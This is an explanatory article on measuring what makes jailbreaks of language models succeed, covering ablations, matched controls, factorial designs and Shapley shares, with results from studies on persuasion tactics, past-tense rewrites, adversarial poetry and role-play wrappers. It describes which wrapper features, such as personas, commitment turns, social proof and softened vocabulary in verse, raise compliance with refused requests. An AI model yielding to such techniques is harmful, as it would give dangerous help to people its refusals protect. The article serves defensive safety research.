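# How to find out what makes a jailbreak succeed: ablations, controls and confounds

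## What it means for part of a prompt to cause a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Companies that release language models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and a reply in which the model declines is called a refusal. The model will often answer the same request when the prompt adds a story in which a character needs the information, an instruction to play a role, a demand for a certain output format, or several of these at once. Below, "request" means the underlying question or task, stated plainly, and "wrapper" means everything an attack puts around it.

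To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers send wrapped requests to a target model, the model whose refusals they are testing. A judge, which may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, then decides whether each response counts as a success. Success usually means compliance, or giving what the request asks for, though studies differ on how to count partial answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the judge scores the attack as successful, under a stated rule for counting attempts. One-shot success is based on a single response, while best-of-k success requires only one successful response out of k.

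An attack success rate (ASR) describes the whole prompt, so finding out which part caused the jailbreak requires testing the parts separately. The usual method is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and seeing how the outcome changes.

Misidentifying the cause of a jailbreak can lead to a poor defence. Suppose a developer concludes that role-play gets prompts past the model, and builds a filter that flags it. If the real cause was the prompt's length, or the vagueness that the role-play added to the request, an attacker can drop the role-play and keep the feature that works, while the filter blocks people writing novels. This example is hypothetical rather than measured, but researchers already build defences on causal findings of this sort. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) estimates which prompt features lead to jailbreaks and feeds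 the resulting causal graph into a tool that recovers the intent behind a disguised query. An incorrect arrow in the graph would therefore misdirect the tool.

### The candidates

Content is what the request asks for, including its topic, how specific it is and how harmful an answer would be. Content can explain a success that might otherwise be credited to the wrapper, because test sets contain requests that hardly need a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large earlier evaluation. When sent as direct requests (in a fresh conversation, with no wrapper), they succeeded at rates from 0.31 to 0.52, depending on the target model. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a request like that succeeds with a wrapper, the wrapper may have had no effect.

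Framing is the situation or purpose that the prompt supplies, such as fiction, research or a hypothetical case. A persona is a role that the prompt assigns to the model or that the user claims. Order is where the pieces appear in the prompt and which conversation turns come before the request. Length is the amount of text, regardless of its meaning. The number of attempts is also a possible cause, although it isn't part of the prompt. With enough tries, even a small chance of compliance makes at least one success nearly certain.

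### The causal question

For the same request and the same model, how would the probability of compliance differ if the experimenter changed one feature of the prompt?

Call each distinct request an item, and each experimental condition an arm, where every arm uses the same set of items. Let arm A contain a persona and arm B lack it. Then pᵢ(A) is the probability that the target model complies with item i in arm A, and pᵢ(B) is the same probability in arm B. These are probabilities because models normally pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal now and an answer a minute later. (Each repeated run of the same item in the same arm is a replicate.) The effect of the persona on item i is pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B), and over n items the average effect is

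Effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)]

In a made-up example with three requests, the model complies with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with the persona, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 without it. The differences are 0, 0.4 and −0.1, so the average effect is 0.1. On the first request, the persona attack succeeds nine times out of ten, but the persona contributes nothing. On the third, the persona makes compliance slightly less likely, which the average hides.

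One successful jailbreak is therefore not enough to identify what caused it. It is a single draw from arm A, so it shows that pᵢ(A) is above zero but provides no information about pᵢ(B).

The notation adapts the potential-outcomes framework from statistics, which *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) sets out for experiments with written material. Each unit has one outcome under treatment and another under control, but the researcher sees only one of them, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it. With a language model, an experimenter can send the same item under both conditions, in fresh conversations, as often as the budget allows. The model must stay the same throughout, which is the reason for testing a snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change.

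So the missing half of the comparison is obtainable. The trouble lies in the words "one feature".

### Why a prompt is an awkward thing to experiment on

Adding a persona to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, pulls its topic toward the persona's line of work, and may make the request itself vaguer. Each of these effects is a potential confound, meaning something that changes along with the feature under test and could itself explain a rise in compliance.

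Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a "compound treatment" of this kind. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical exam questions, the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left gender unchanged and had one sentence of each question paraphrased, the answers changed on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable figure. Most of the apparent gender effect could therefore be the model's general sensitivity to wording. The same method did find a clear gender bias when the task was to guess occupations from biographies. Refusing a request is a different behaviour from answering an exam question, so the 14% figure should not be applied to jailbreaks, but jailbreak experiments still need a second arm like the paraphrase for comparison.

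An edit can also change the unstated assumptions behind a model's reply. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a grocery shopper and varied the price of 40 products. When they asked it to fill in other details of the scene, raising today's price also raised the prices it gave for the last visit and for the competing product. The simulated demand curve was an upside-down U, while the curve from about a thousand human respondents had the usual downward slope. A prompt that introduces the user as a nurse could similarly change what the reply takes for granted about who is asking and why. Stating those background facts in the prompt holds them constant, but Gui and Toubia found that it also makes them artificially prominent in the model's decision.

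Some bundled factors are easy to separate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and American subjects in English, so any apparent cultural difference might have been due to language. Running each identity in each language would separate the two. This is called a factorial design, which tests combinations of components instead of removing one at a time.

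### The assumption behind every such comparison

Political scientists ran into this problem with speeches and campaign advertisements. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) uses the term latent treatment for a feature, such as the negativity of an advertisement, that an experimenter can change only by changing the text that carries it. A persona is a latent treatment in this sense. The researcher uses a rule, which Egami and colleagues call a codebook function, to label each text 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Everything else in the text that might affect the reader is an unmeasured treatment.

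Randomisation is the standard remedy for confounding, but assigning texts to readers at random makes only the groups of readers alike, not the texts. Fong and Grimmer show that comparing the average outcomes for texts with and without the feature of interest gives the right answer if at least one of two conditions holds: the unmeasured features are distributed in the same way in both sets of texts, or they don't affect the outcome. For jailbreaks, this means that prompts with and without a persona must match, on the whole, in features such as length, vagueness and topic, or the model's compliance must not depend on those features.

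In their invented example, negative advertising itself lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. But negative advertisements also differ from the rest in how often they discuss policy, which has its own effect on turnout. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore overstates the drop as 10.7 points, even though every voter received a randomly assigned text.

As Fong and Grimmer point out, every possible confounder of this type is in the text, so a researcher who can think of it can measure it and adjust for it. But the adjustment only works if the features vary separately. If every persona prompt in the study is long and every other prompt is short, no statistical method can separate the effect of persona from that of length. A cleaner approach is to use a matched control, a prompt that resembles the attack in everything except the feature under test. A similar control for the request is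 a benign counterpart, a harmless request with the same topic and form as a refused one. It helps to show whether the model is reacting to harm or to the appearance of harm.

Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for a feature that is a consequence of the treatment, which limits how closely a control should match. In their view, the harsh tone of a negative advertisement is part of what makes it negative. Similarly, a persona is expressed through its wording, so subtracting every trace of that wording may leave no "persona effect" to measure. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing a feature while the text's other attributes stay fixed from the effect of assigning a label, which may change those attributes too. A company that wants to know how risky role-play prompts are as people actually write them needs the second quantity, while the first is needed to explain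 why they work. Both are legitimate, but a study should choose one and keep to it as its estimand, the exact quantity it is trying to estimate, including the population of requests and the counting rule.

### One prompt, or a kind of prompt

An experiment that gets all of this right for one persona prompt and its matched control establishes a result only for that exact wording. "Personas cause jailbreaks" is a claim about persona prompts in general, and one pair of prompts is not enough to support it.

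Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments in two leading political science journals and found that 97% of the survey experiments used only one text per condition. Such a study measures a local effect, which depends on whatever else that text contained. They propose writing many versions instead. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 versions of a statement about past US commitments. The statement raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.7 in a replication. Many of the texts mentioned dates, which might have had their own effect, but having many versions let them adjust for this afterward. The adjusted estimates were 4.7 and 2.5.

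Texts coded as the same treatment can differ a great deal. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, a 2018 preprint by Egami, Fong and colleagues, describes two hypothetical candidate biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Under a codebook that records only "military service", both get the same code. Under one that records only "persona", a kindly pharmacist and a criminal mastermind would also get the same code.

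Inferring the cause of a particular jailbreak's success from a general pattern is no safer than the reverse. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work on model internals for finding general concepts that cause refusal without using them to explain why a particular jailbreak succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the meteor that killed the dinosaurs as an example of a cause that operated only once, with no regularity behind it. It also gives the example of a cock that crows before every sunrise without causing it. Similarly, a persona could appear often in collections of successful attacks without contributing to their success.

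### Necessary and sufficient

"The persona caused the jailbreak" can mean that the attack would have failed without the persona, or that adding the persona to a failing request is enough to make it succeed. Removing the persona from the full attack tests the first claim, and adding only the persona to the direct request tests the second. These two ablation experiments can give different results because the effect of one component may depend on which others are present, which is called an interaction. John Stuart Mill held that the cause, properly speaking, is the whole set of factors that together suffice for the effect, including the absence of anything that would have prevented it. On that view, a persona is at most one member of a set that also includes the request and the model's training.

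Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define both readings exactly. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the factor would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. They prove that success rates alone do not determine either probability, even in an unconfounded experiment, and they derive bounds on each.

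Suppose 60 of 100 requests succeed with the persona and 20 succeed without it. Of the 60, at most 20 would have succeeded anyway, so at least 40 needed the persona. All 60 needed it if the 20 that succeed without it are all different requests. The probability of necessity therefore lies between two thirds and one. Similarly, of the 80 requests that fail without the persona, between 40 and 60 succeed with it, so the probability of sufficiency lies between a half and three quarters. The lower figures are exact if the persona never turns a success into a failure. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is doubtful for jailbreaks, because a clumsy persona could easily make the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

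Epidemiologists are limited to such ranges because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. Jailbreak researchers can run every request in both arms and count how many succeed in both, at least when the model's replies are close to repeatable. This count requires the result for each request, not just the overall success rate in each arm.

### From a number to a verdict

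Even when two success rates are correct, they support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak, T, has an ASR of 0.65 on some system, compared with 0.40 for an existing method, C. These rates establish the descriptive claim that T succeeded more often than C in these runs, on these requests and according to this judge.

They compare it with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment would do better among patients in general is inferential. It goes beyond the people in the study, so it must account for sampling error. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, and it needs a further argument that three-year survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost might matter too. If the researchers had compared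 two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they studied, because the two estimands are different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies make this mistake, which medical researchers would not, for instance by comparing a best-of-k rate for one method with a one-shot rate for another.

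A claim that part of a prompt caused the jailbreak needs still more evidence. Even if T beats C on a fair count and over the right population of requests, the comparison is still between two whole texts. Egami and colleagues liken such comparisons to the A/B tests that companies run on rival versions of a page, which can pick a winner without identifying the feature that made it win. If T has a persona, is three times as long as C and puts the request last, the 25-point gap measures the combined effect of all these differences. To attribute any of it to the persona, the team needs another arm that differs from T in the persona and as little else as possible.

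## Matched-control experiments on framing, persona and style

The direct request is the obvious control for a jailbreak, but it is a poor one for finding out which part of the wrapper matters. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how to make a regulated drug, and ran each version of the prompt a thousand times. When they sent the request alone, the model complied 0.7% of the time. When they put praise for the model and a polite lead-in before it, compliance was 99.6%. It looks as if flattery did it. But they also had a control prompt with the same lead-in, in which the praise went to human beings instead, and there the model complied 99.9% of the time. Flattery therefore can't be what took compliance from almost never to almost always, because the text that the two prompts shared was enough. (It might still have an effect in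 a prompt that left some room for one.)

### The paired design

A matched pair consists of a treatment prompt, which has the feature under test, and a control of similar length, tone and setting. Any earlier turns should also match. Where a prompt needed an opening exchange, Meincke and colleagues sampled the model's first reply once and reused it in every later conversation, so that a helpful first reply couldn't favour one condition by chance.

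Choosing a control is harder than it looks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two early examples, now mainly of interest for their controls. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. They suspected that a refusal was unlikely to follow such an opening. However, the instruction also made the prompt longer and gave the model a harmless task, either of which might have contributed to the attack's success. So they kept the instruction but changed the required opening to a plain greeting. GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which showed that the attack depended on what the opening said and that requiring a set opening was not enough.

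Their other attack gave the model rules against using common refusal phrases. For the control they inverted the rules, for instance by inviting the model to apologise, and GPT-4 then gave no restricted answers on the test set. This is good evidence that the content of the rules matters, but weaker evidence of how much. Unlike a greeting, which is neutral, an invitation to apologise pushes the model toward refusal. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of requests, neutral rules of the same length would succeed on 40%, and the inverted rules succeed on none. The experiment would then show a gap of 60 percentage points, although the rules against refusing add only 20 points over neutral rules.

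A third arm with the direct request helps to show how much of the gap between treatment and control comes from the treatment raising compliance and how much from the control lowering it. In one of the pilot prompts in *Call Me A Jerk*, the user appealed to a feeling of family with the model and asked for an insult. The model complied 46.5% of the time, against 2.1% with the control, in which the user complained of being misunderstood. When the same request was sent alone, the model complied 18.8% of the time. So about 17 of the 44 percentage points came from the control lowering compliance, perhaps because the model responded to the complaint with sympathy instead of an insult.

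Matched pairs, like single texts, need several versions. With n requests and m pairs of wordings for the same feature, the average effect becomes

Effect = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [pᵢⱼ(T) − pᵢⱼ(C)]

where pᵢⱼ(T) is the probability of compliance with request i under the treatment prompt of pair j, and pᵢⱼ(C) is the same for its control. Suppose a researcher writes five pairs for claimed authority and finds effects of 30, 10, 5, 0 and −5 points. The average is 8, with a standard error of about 6. A study that happened to use only the first pair would have reported 30, and running that pair ten thousand times would only have pinned down the 30 more precisely. Researchers who study persuasion in the other direction, by models of people, sometimes take this precaution already. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, the researchers wrote three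 versions of the instruction that asks a model for a persuasive message.

### Seven persuasion principles

The pilot led to a much larger experiment, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in work on people. They used three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each of the six requests asked for help making a different regulated substance. For every principle, the researchers wrote a treatment prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, request, principle and prompt type (treatment or control),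 for a total of 126,000.

Compliance was 35.3% in the control arms and 51.3% in the treatment arms. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the average for each principle over all models and requests, and shows how the control and treatment prompts differ in the published example.

| Principle | What the treatment changes | Control | Treatment |
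|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user copied out some notes by hand, not with a camera | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Technical data imply that the system will soon restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | An added clause mentions that students commonly look into this | 57% | 76% |
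| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Some of these pairs are matched about as closely as prose allows. In the authority example, both versions include the famous scientist and the stranger, and differ only in which of them asks, so the presence of the famous name can't explain the gap by itself. The unity example replaces a stranger with a sister. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that this change took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 6% to 66% on one of the requests. That result is for one model and one request, though; the average gain for the pair was 22 points.

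The commitment pair is much less closely matched. Its treatment includes an earlier question and the model's full answer, and its control has neither. The two arms therefore differ in the number of turns, the amount of text and the presence of a worked answer on a neighbouring topic, as well as in any pressure on the model to be consistent. A better control would open with a question that the model also answers but that commits it to nothing related. Such a control might not shrink the effect, since *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that a harmless earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models tested. Still, the 36-point gain reflects all the differences between the arms. Without the commitment pair, the average gain over the other six principles is about 12 points instead of 16.

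That control can also serve as a baseline for the other treatments. In the published example it is the direct request, and if it was the same in all the other cells, the direct request succeeded 47% of the time. On the same requests and models, the authority, liking, reciprocity and unity treatments averaged 35%, 26%, 31% and 45%. All four did worse than the direct request, and their own controls did even worse.

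This doesn't make the matched comparisons wrong. When a prompt sets up a scene in which someone makes a request, a sister gets more out of the models than a stranger does. But the scene itself seems to make the models more cautious, and using a sister roughly offsets that. The paper concludes that a malicious user needs only well-known persuasion tactics, not technical tricks. The averages for commitment, scarcity and social proof are consistent with that. For the other four, a malicious user would on average have done as well or better without the persuasion.

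#### Wordings and rankings

Meincke and colleagues point out that the averages also can't be used to rank the principles. They tested each principle with one pair of prompts, and they found that the effects varied a good deal with how a principle was worded. A claim that social proof beats authority would be a claim about two pairs of prompts, with controls that start from 57% and 25%.

The choice of wordings is another problem. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, Dolan (2026) quotes two of the researchers as saying that compliance plummets when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The researchers had to be subtler with those models, so they buried the time pressure in a long list of dull details. Jordan describes the study as preregistered, which rules out changing the analysis after seeing the final data. But a wording found by trial and error is still likely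 to be more effective than the average wording of its kind. The 16 points are therefore best read as the effect of skilfully worded persuasion, and clumsy persuasion may well reduce compliance.

The study has no paraphrase arm like the one Yang and colleagues used, so it doesn't directly measure how much compliance varies whenever a prompt is edited. But compliance rose in all seven pairs, which would happen only once in 128 tries if the edits moved it up or down at random. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers had refined some of the wordings beforehand. Even so, the evidence that persuasive wordings like these raise compliance over their matched controls is stronger than the evidence for any single principle.

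The same interview includes a tighter contrast. The researchers told Dolan that a model is more likely to comply if the prompt cites a survey of people who said it should, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. Both versions contain a survey and an endorsement, so only the identity of the respondents can explain the difference. The researchers gave no figures.

#### Which requests the result covers

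To choose the six requests, the researchers started with the US federal drug schedules and a government list of regulated chemicals, sorted the candidates by pharmacological category, and ran a baseline pilot on all of them. They then drew one substance per category from those on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The requests are therefore not a random sample of what models refuse, but this is a sensible way to find requests on which an effect can show up, and much better than picking them by hand. The main experiment measured the control rates again, so the selection doesn't bias the difference between the arms.

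The experiment measures the effect of persuasion only on borderline requests. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If it multiplied the odds by the same factor for a request that the model answers 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 1.9%, a gain of about one point. Nobody knows whether the factor would be the same, and the pilot gives some reason to doubt it, since its authority prompt raised compliance with the drug request from 4.7% to 95.2%. We therefore can't tell from the 16-point average how persuasion affects the requests that models refuse most firmly, which are the ones safety teams worry about most.

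Newer models often hedge, so the researchers scored responses at three levels: refusal, partial compliance (naming reagents but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures) and full compliance. According to Dolan, the 35.3% figure counts compliance "in some capacity". If that includes partial compliance, a model that went from refusing to naming a few reagents counts as much toward the figure as one that went from refusing to giving a complete procedure.

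### Whether newer models are harder to persuade

Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points in the pilot, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but by 16 points in the main study. Knowledge at Wharton treats the smaller effect as good news and suggests that newer models are harder to persuade than older ones.

The comparison doesn't show this, though it may be true, because the pilot and the main study differed in several ways. The pilot used GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering, and the main study used three models that do. The pilot's requests were for an insult and one regulated drug, while the main study's were for six substances from the borderline band. The pilot judged compliance as yes or no, and the main study used a three-level scale. The prompts also changed. In the pilot, the authority figure was a well-known AI developer, and the control prompt attributed the request to someone who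 knew nothing about AI. Any of these differences could have changed the effect.

The pilot contains cleaner comparisons. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4o mini with three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 conversations, and the average effect was 28 points. Changing the requests had reduced the effect by more than ten points, even though the model had not improved.

They also ran the same set-up on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. Of the 49 combinations of request and principle, 12 already had 100% compliance in the control arm, so no increase was possible, and 10 had no compliance in either arm. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. That 10-point increase overstates the effect because it leaves out the 22 combinations where nothing changed. Averaged over all 49, the increase was less than 6 points, compared with 28 or more on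 GPT-4o mini.

The choice of model makes a large difference even when the wordings, requests and scoring are the same. Progress over time is very unlikely to explain this, because the snapshots of the two models date from July and August 2024, only weeks apart. The newer models in the main study were tested with different prompts and requests, so their 16 points shouldn't be taken as evidence that they are easier to persuade than GPT-4o. The remark about models that rebel against obvious tactics is probably the best evidence for the optimistic reading. Testing that reading would require running the old prompts and requests on the new models and scoring the results by the old rule.

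### Tense and verse

Researchers can add a framing or persona around a request without changing its wording, but changing the style means rewriting the request. They usually have another language model do the rewriting, which introduces a confound.

In a 2024 experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, compared past-tense rewrites of harmful requests with future-tense ones. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and counted a success if any of the 20 versions worked. On GPT-4o the ASR was 88%, compared with 1% for the direct requests. When they repeated the procedure in the future tense, with the same rewriting model and number of attempts, the ASR was 61%. Most of the 87-point gain on GPT-4o therefore came from things the two versions had in common, such as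 being rewritten and having 20 chances, rather than from the past tense.

The result was quite different on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 53% for the past tense and only 5% for the future tense. The past tense scored higher on all eight models in the main comparison, by 4 to 49 percentage points. Without the future-tense arm, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have appeared to share the same weakness, with one somewhat more vulnerable than the other.

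The control is imperfect because a demand for a finished text can turn into a milder question about how people used to write such texts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed something like this with OpenAI's o1 models, which sometimes gave general information on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself. A further arm, in which the same model rewrote each request as a present-tense question, would have helped separate the effect of tense from the effect of changing the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat historical questions as more benign, or that harmful requests in the training data were more often about the future or hypothetical events, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

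Turning a prompt into verse is a more drastic rewrite. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported that doing this to 1,200 harmful prompts raised the average attack success rate across 25 models from 8.08% to 43.07%. They concluded that a change of style alone is enough to get past safety training, but acknowledged that they hadn't isolated which features of poetry were responsible.

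A model asked to rewrite a prompt as a poem changes more than its form. The prompt tends to become less explicit, because metaphors replace the plain names of harmful things. It may become less specific, if the poem only alludes to what the prose spelled out, or more specific, if the model adds a demand for a method. It nearly always gets longer. Bisconti and colleagues used one rewriting model and one instruction, which forbade the model to enrich the harmful content, but they did not also have it rewrite the prompts as ordinary prose. The 35-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of verse and rewriting.

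In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up from the same research group, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate which features of the poems matter. They tested one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, and found an ASR of 10.44% on 1,197 prose prompts and 46.92% on 1,200 poems. They told the rewriting model to preserve the original intent, but also to mask the request and ask for practical guidance. A poem made this way may ask for something more usable than its prose original did, in which case the two no longer contain the same request.

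For the ablations, they listed the devices that make up a poem: word choice, syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form, imagery, and sound patterns such as alliteration. They tested each device, and some combinations, on 30 pairs of prose and verse. They removed the device from poems that had succeeded, which roughly tests whether it is necessary, and added it to prose that the model had refused, which roughly tests whether it is sufficient. On average, about 16% of the outcomes changed in each direction. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding it to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into successes.

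Then they looked at the 7 and found that the reason was word choice, not rhyme. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that usually trigger a refusal with synonyms that didn't. When they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed. Swapping in fairly neutral terms had no such effect. This is probably the most informative experiment in the paper, but unfortunately they give no count for it. It suggests that a good part of the "poetry effect" comes from a loss of explicitness, which one could also produce in prose.

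They argue more broadly that no single device is responsible, and that successes come from an accumulation of stylistic irregularities together with the softer vocabulary. The data fit the claim about single devices, at least for devices with large effects, but with only 30 pairs, five changes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 35%. It is also unclear how many outcomes an irrelevant edit would have changed. All the poems in the test had succeeded and all the prose had failed, so any change in outcome had to be in the expected direction. The paraphrases in the clinical experiment by Yang and colleagues changed answers almost as often, and a plain paraphrase arm would have shown how often rewording alone changed the outcome here.

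The claim about accumulation is less well supported. It rests largely on worked examples. In one, a poem kept succeeding as the researchers removed its metre and other devices, and failed only when almost nothing poetic was left. By then much of the wording had changed too.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier word while it produces the next one. A simple classifier using the attention patterns could distinguish verse prompts from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, its accuracy at predicting whether an attack would succeed was only about 66%. The model evidently processes poems differently, so the jailbreaks probably don't succeed because it fails to detect the format. But the attention patterns that distinguish verse from prose don't necessarily cause compliance, and they predict it only weakly.

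Length is an unresolved confound in both verse studies. The poems in the Qwen3-14B experiment were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. The researchers averaged attention over words to keep this from distorting their attention measurements, but they made no similar correction for the attack success rates. The missing control is to rewrite each poem as prose with the same vocabulary, vagueness and length, then count how many of the successful attacks still work.

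## Testing components in combination

A matched pair changes only one feature of the prompt, but the rest of the prompt can still determine the result. In the flattery experiment, a polite lead-in had already brought compliance to almost 100%, so praise could not raise it much further. The same problem affects a common kind of ablation, which removes the components of a working attack one at a time.

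Suppose an attack consists of a persona and an instruction about the output. A researcher measures the ASR with both, with each alone and with neither. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| | The attack needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with neither component | 5% | 5% |
| ASR with the persona alone | 10% | 60% |
| ASR with the instruction alone | 10% | 60% |
| ASR with both | 70% | 62% |
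| Loss from removing either one | 60 points | 2 points |
| Gain from adding either one alone | 5 points | 55 points |
| Interaction | +55 points | −53 points |
| Shapley share of each | 32.5 points | 28.5 points |

When the attack needs both components, removing either one lowers the success rate by 60 points. These losses add up to 120 points, but the whole wrapper raised the rate by only 65, so they can't be separate shares of that gain. A researcher who instead adds one component to the direct request sees a gain of 5 points and may conclude that the component hardly matters.

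When either component is enough, removing one lowers the ASR by only 2 points. An ablation table would make both components look useless, and a developer who blocked one of them would still face an ASR of 60%. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two parts of a model do an identical job and only one is necessary. Removing them one at a time gives both an importance of zero. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for predicting which AI model suits a task, reports a similar result. A model's name and its written description each helped a good deal alone but added much less when the other was present, and removing one feature at a time obscured this overlap.

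A factorial design includes both removals and additions, and it uses runs more efficiently because every run contributes to the estimate for every component. In a worked example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), switching from varying one factor at a time to a factorial design narrowed the confidence intervals by about a third, with slightly fewer runs.

### Main effects, interactions and Shapley shares

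Write v(A) for the ASR when the prompt contains only component A, v(AB) when it contains A and B, and v(0) for the direct request. Then

Main effect of A = ½ {[v(A) − v(0)] + [v(AB) − v(B)]}

Interaction of A and B = [v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(0)]

A's main effect is the average of its contributions with and without B. The interaction is how much B's presence changes A's contribution. In the case where the attack needs both, A adds 60 points with B and 5 without it, so the interaction is +55. Where either is enough, A adds 2 points with B and 55 without it, so the interaction is −53. A negative interaction means that the components together gain less than the sum of their separate gains, which can happen even if neither hinders the other.

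*Mind the instructions* (2023), a study of prompt design, points out that researchers can interpret main effects directly only if the factors don't interact. The invented cases, for example, have similar main effects (32.5 and 28.5 points), but the two attacks call for different defences.

The Shapley share comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the components one by one, in every possible order, and average what each one gains when its turn comes. With two components there are only two orders, so the share equals the main effect. With three, the formula for A is

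Share of A = ⅓[v(A) − v(0)] + ⅙[v(AB) − v(B)] + ⅙[v(AC) − v(C)] + ⅓[v(ABC) − v(BC)]

The main effect gives each of these four gains a weight of ¼ instead. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats single removal, single addition and the Shapley share as different weightings of the same set of gains. Of these measures, only the Shapley shares are guaranteed to add up exactly to the gain from the whole wrapper.

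That makes it a convenient way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a filter blocks a component. The credit also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. If an attack works only when two components are both present, each gets half the credit. If the researcher instead counts two sentences of one component separately, and both are essential, each of the three pieces gets a third. The other component's credit then falls from a half to a third, even though the prompt is the same.

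### Eight versions of a role-play prompt

The most thorough factorial experiment on a jailbreak wrapper is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. They divided each wrapper into a persona before the request, a scenario around it, and closing instructions that gave the task, rules and answer format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3), using 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests.

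The researchers measured harmful compliance, which they defined as concrete help toward a harmful goal, including partial help. They published average rates across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 for all eight combinations. Harmful compliance was 13.9% for the direct request, between 17.7% and 26.4% with one component, between 50.5% and 65.8% with two, and 80.2% with all three. The table shows each component's contribution in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the eight published rates.

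| Component | Added to the direct request | Removed from the full wrapper | Main effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | −14.4 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | −29.3 | 26.7 | 23.6 |
| Closing instructions | +12.5 | −29.7 | 30.5 | 27.4 |

Added one at a time, the three components gain a total of 22 points, but the full wrapper gains 66. All four measures rank the components in the same order, but the gaps between components vary by measure. The closing instructions look more than twice as important as the scenario when each is added alone, but almost equally important when each is removed.

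With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to a prompt that had the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4.

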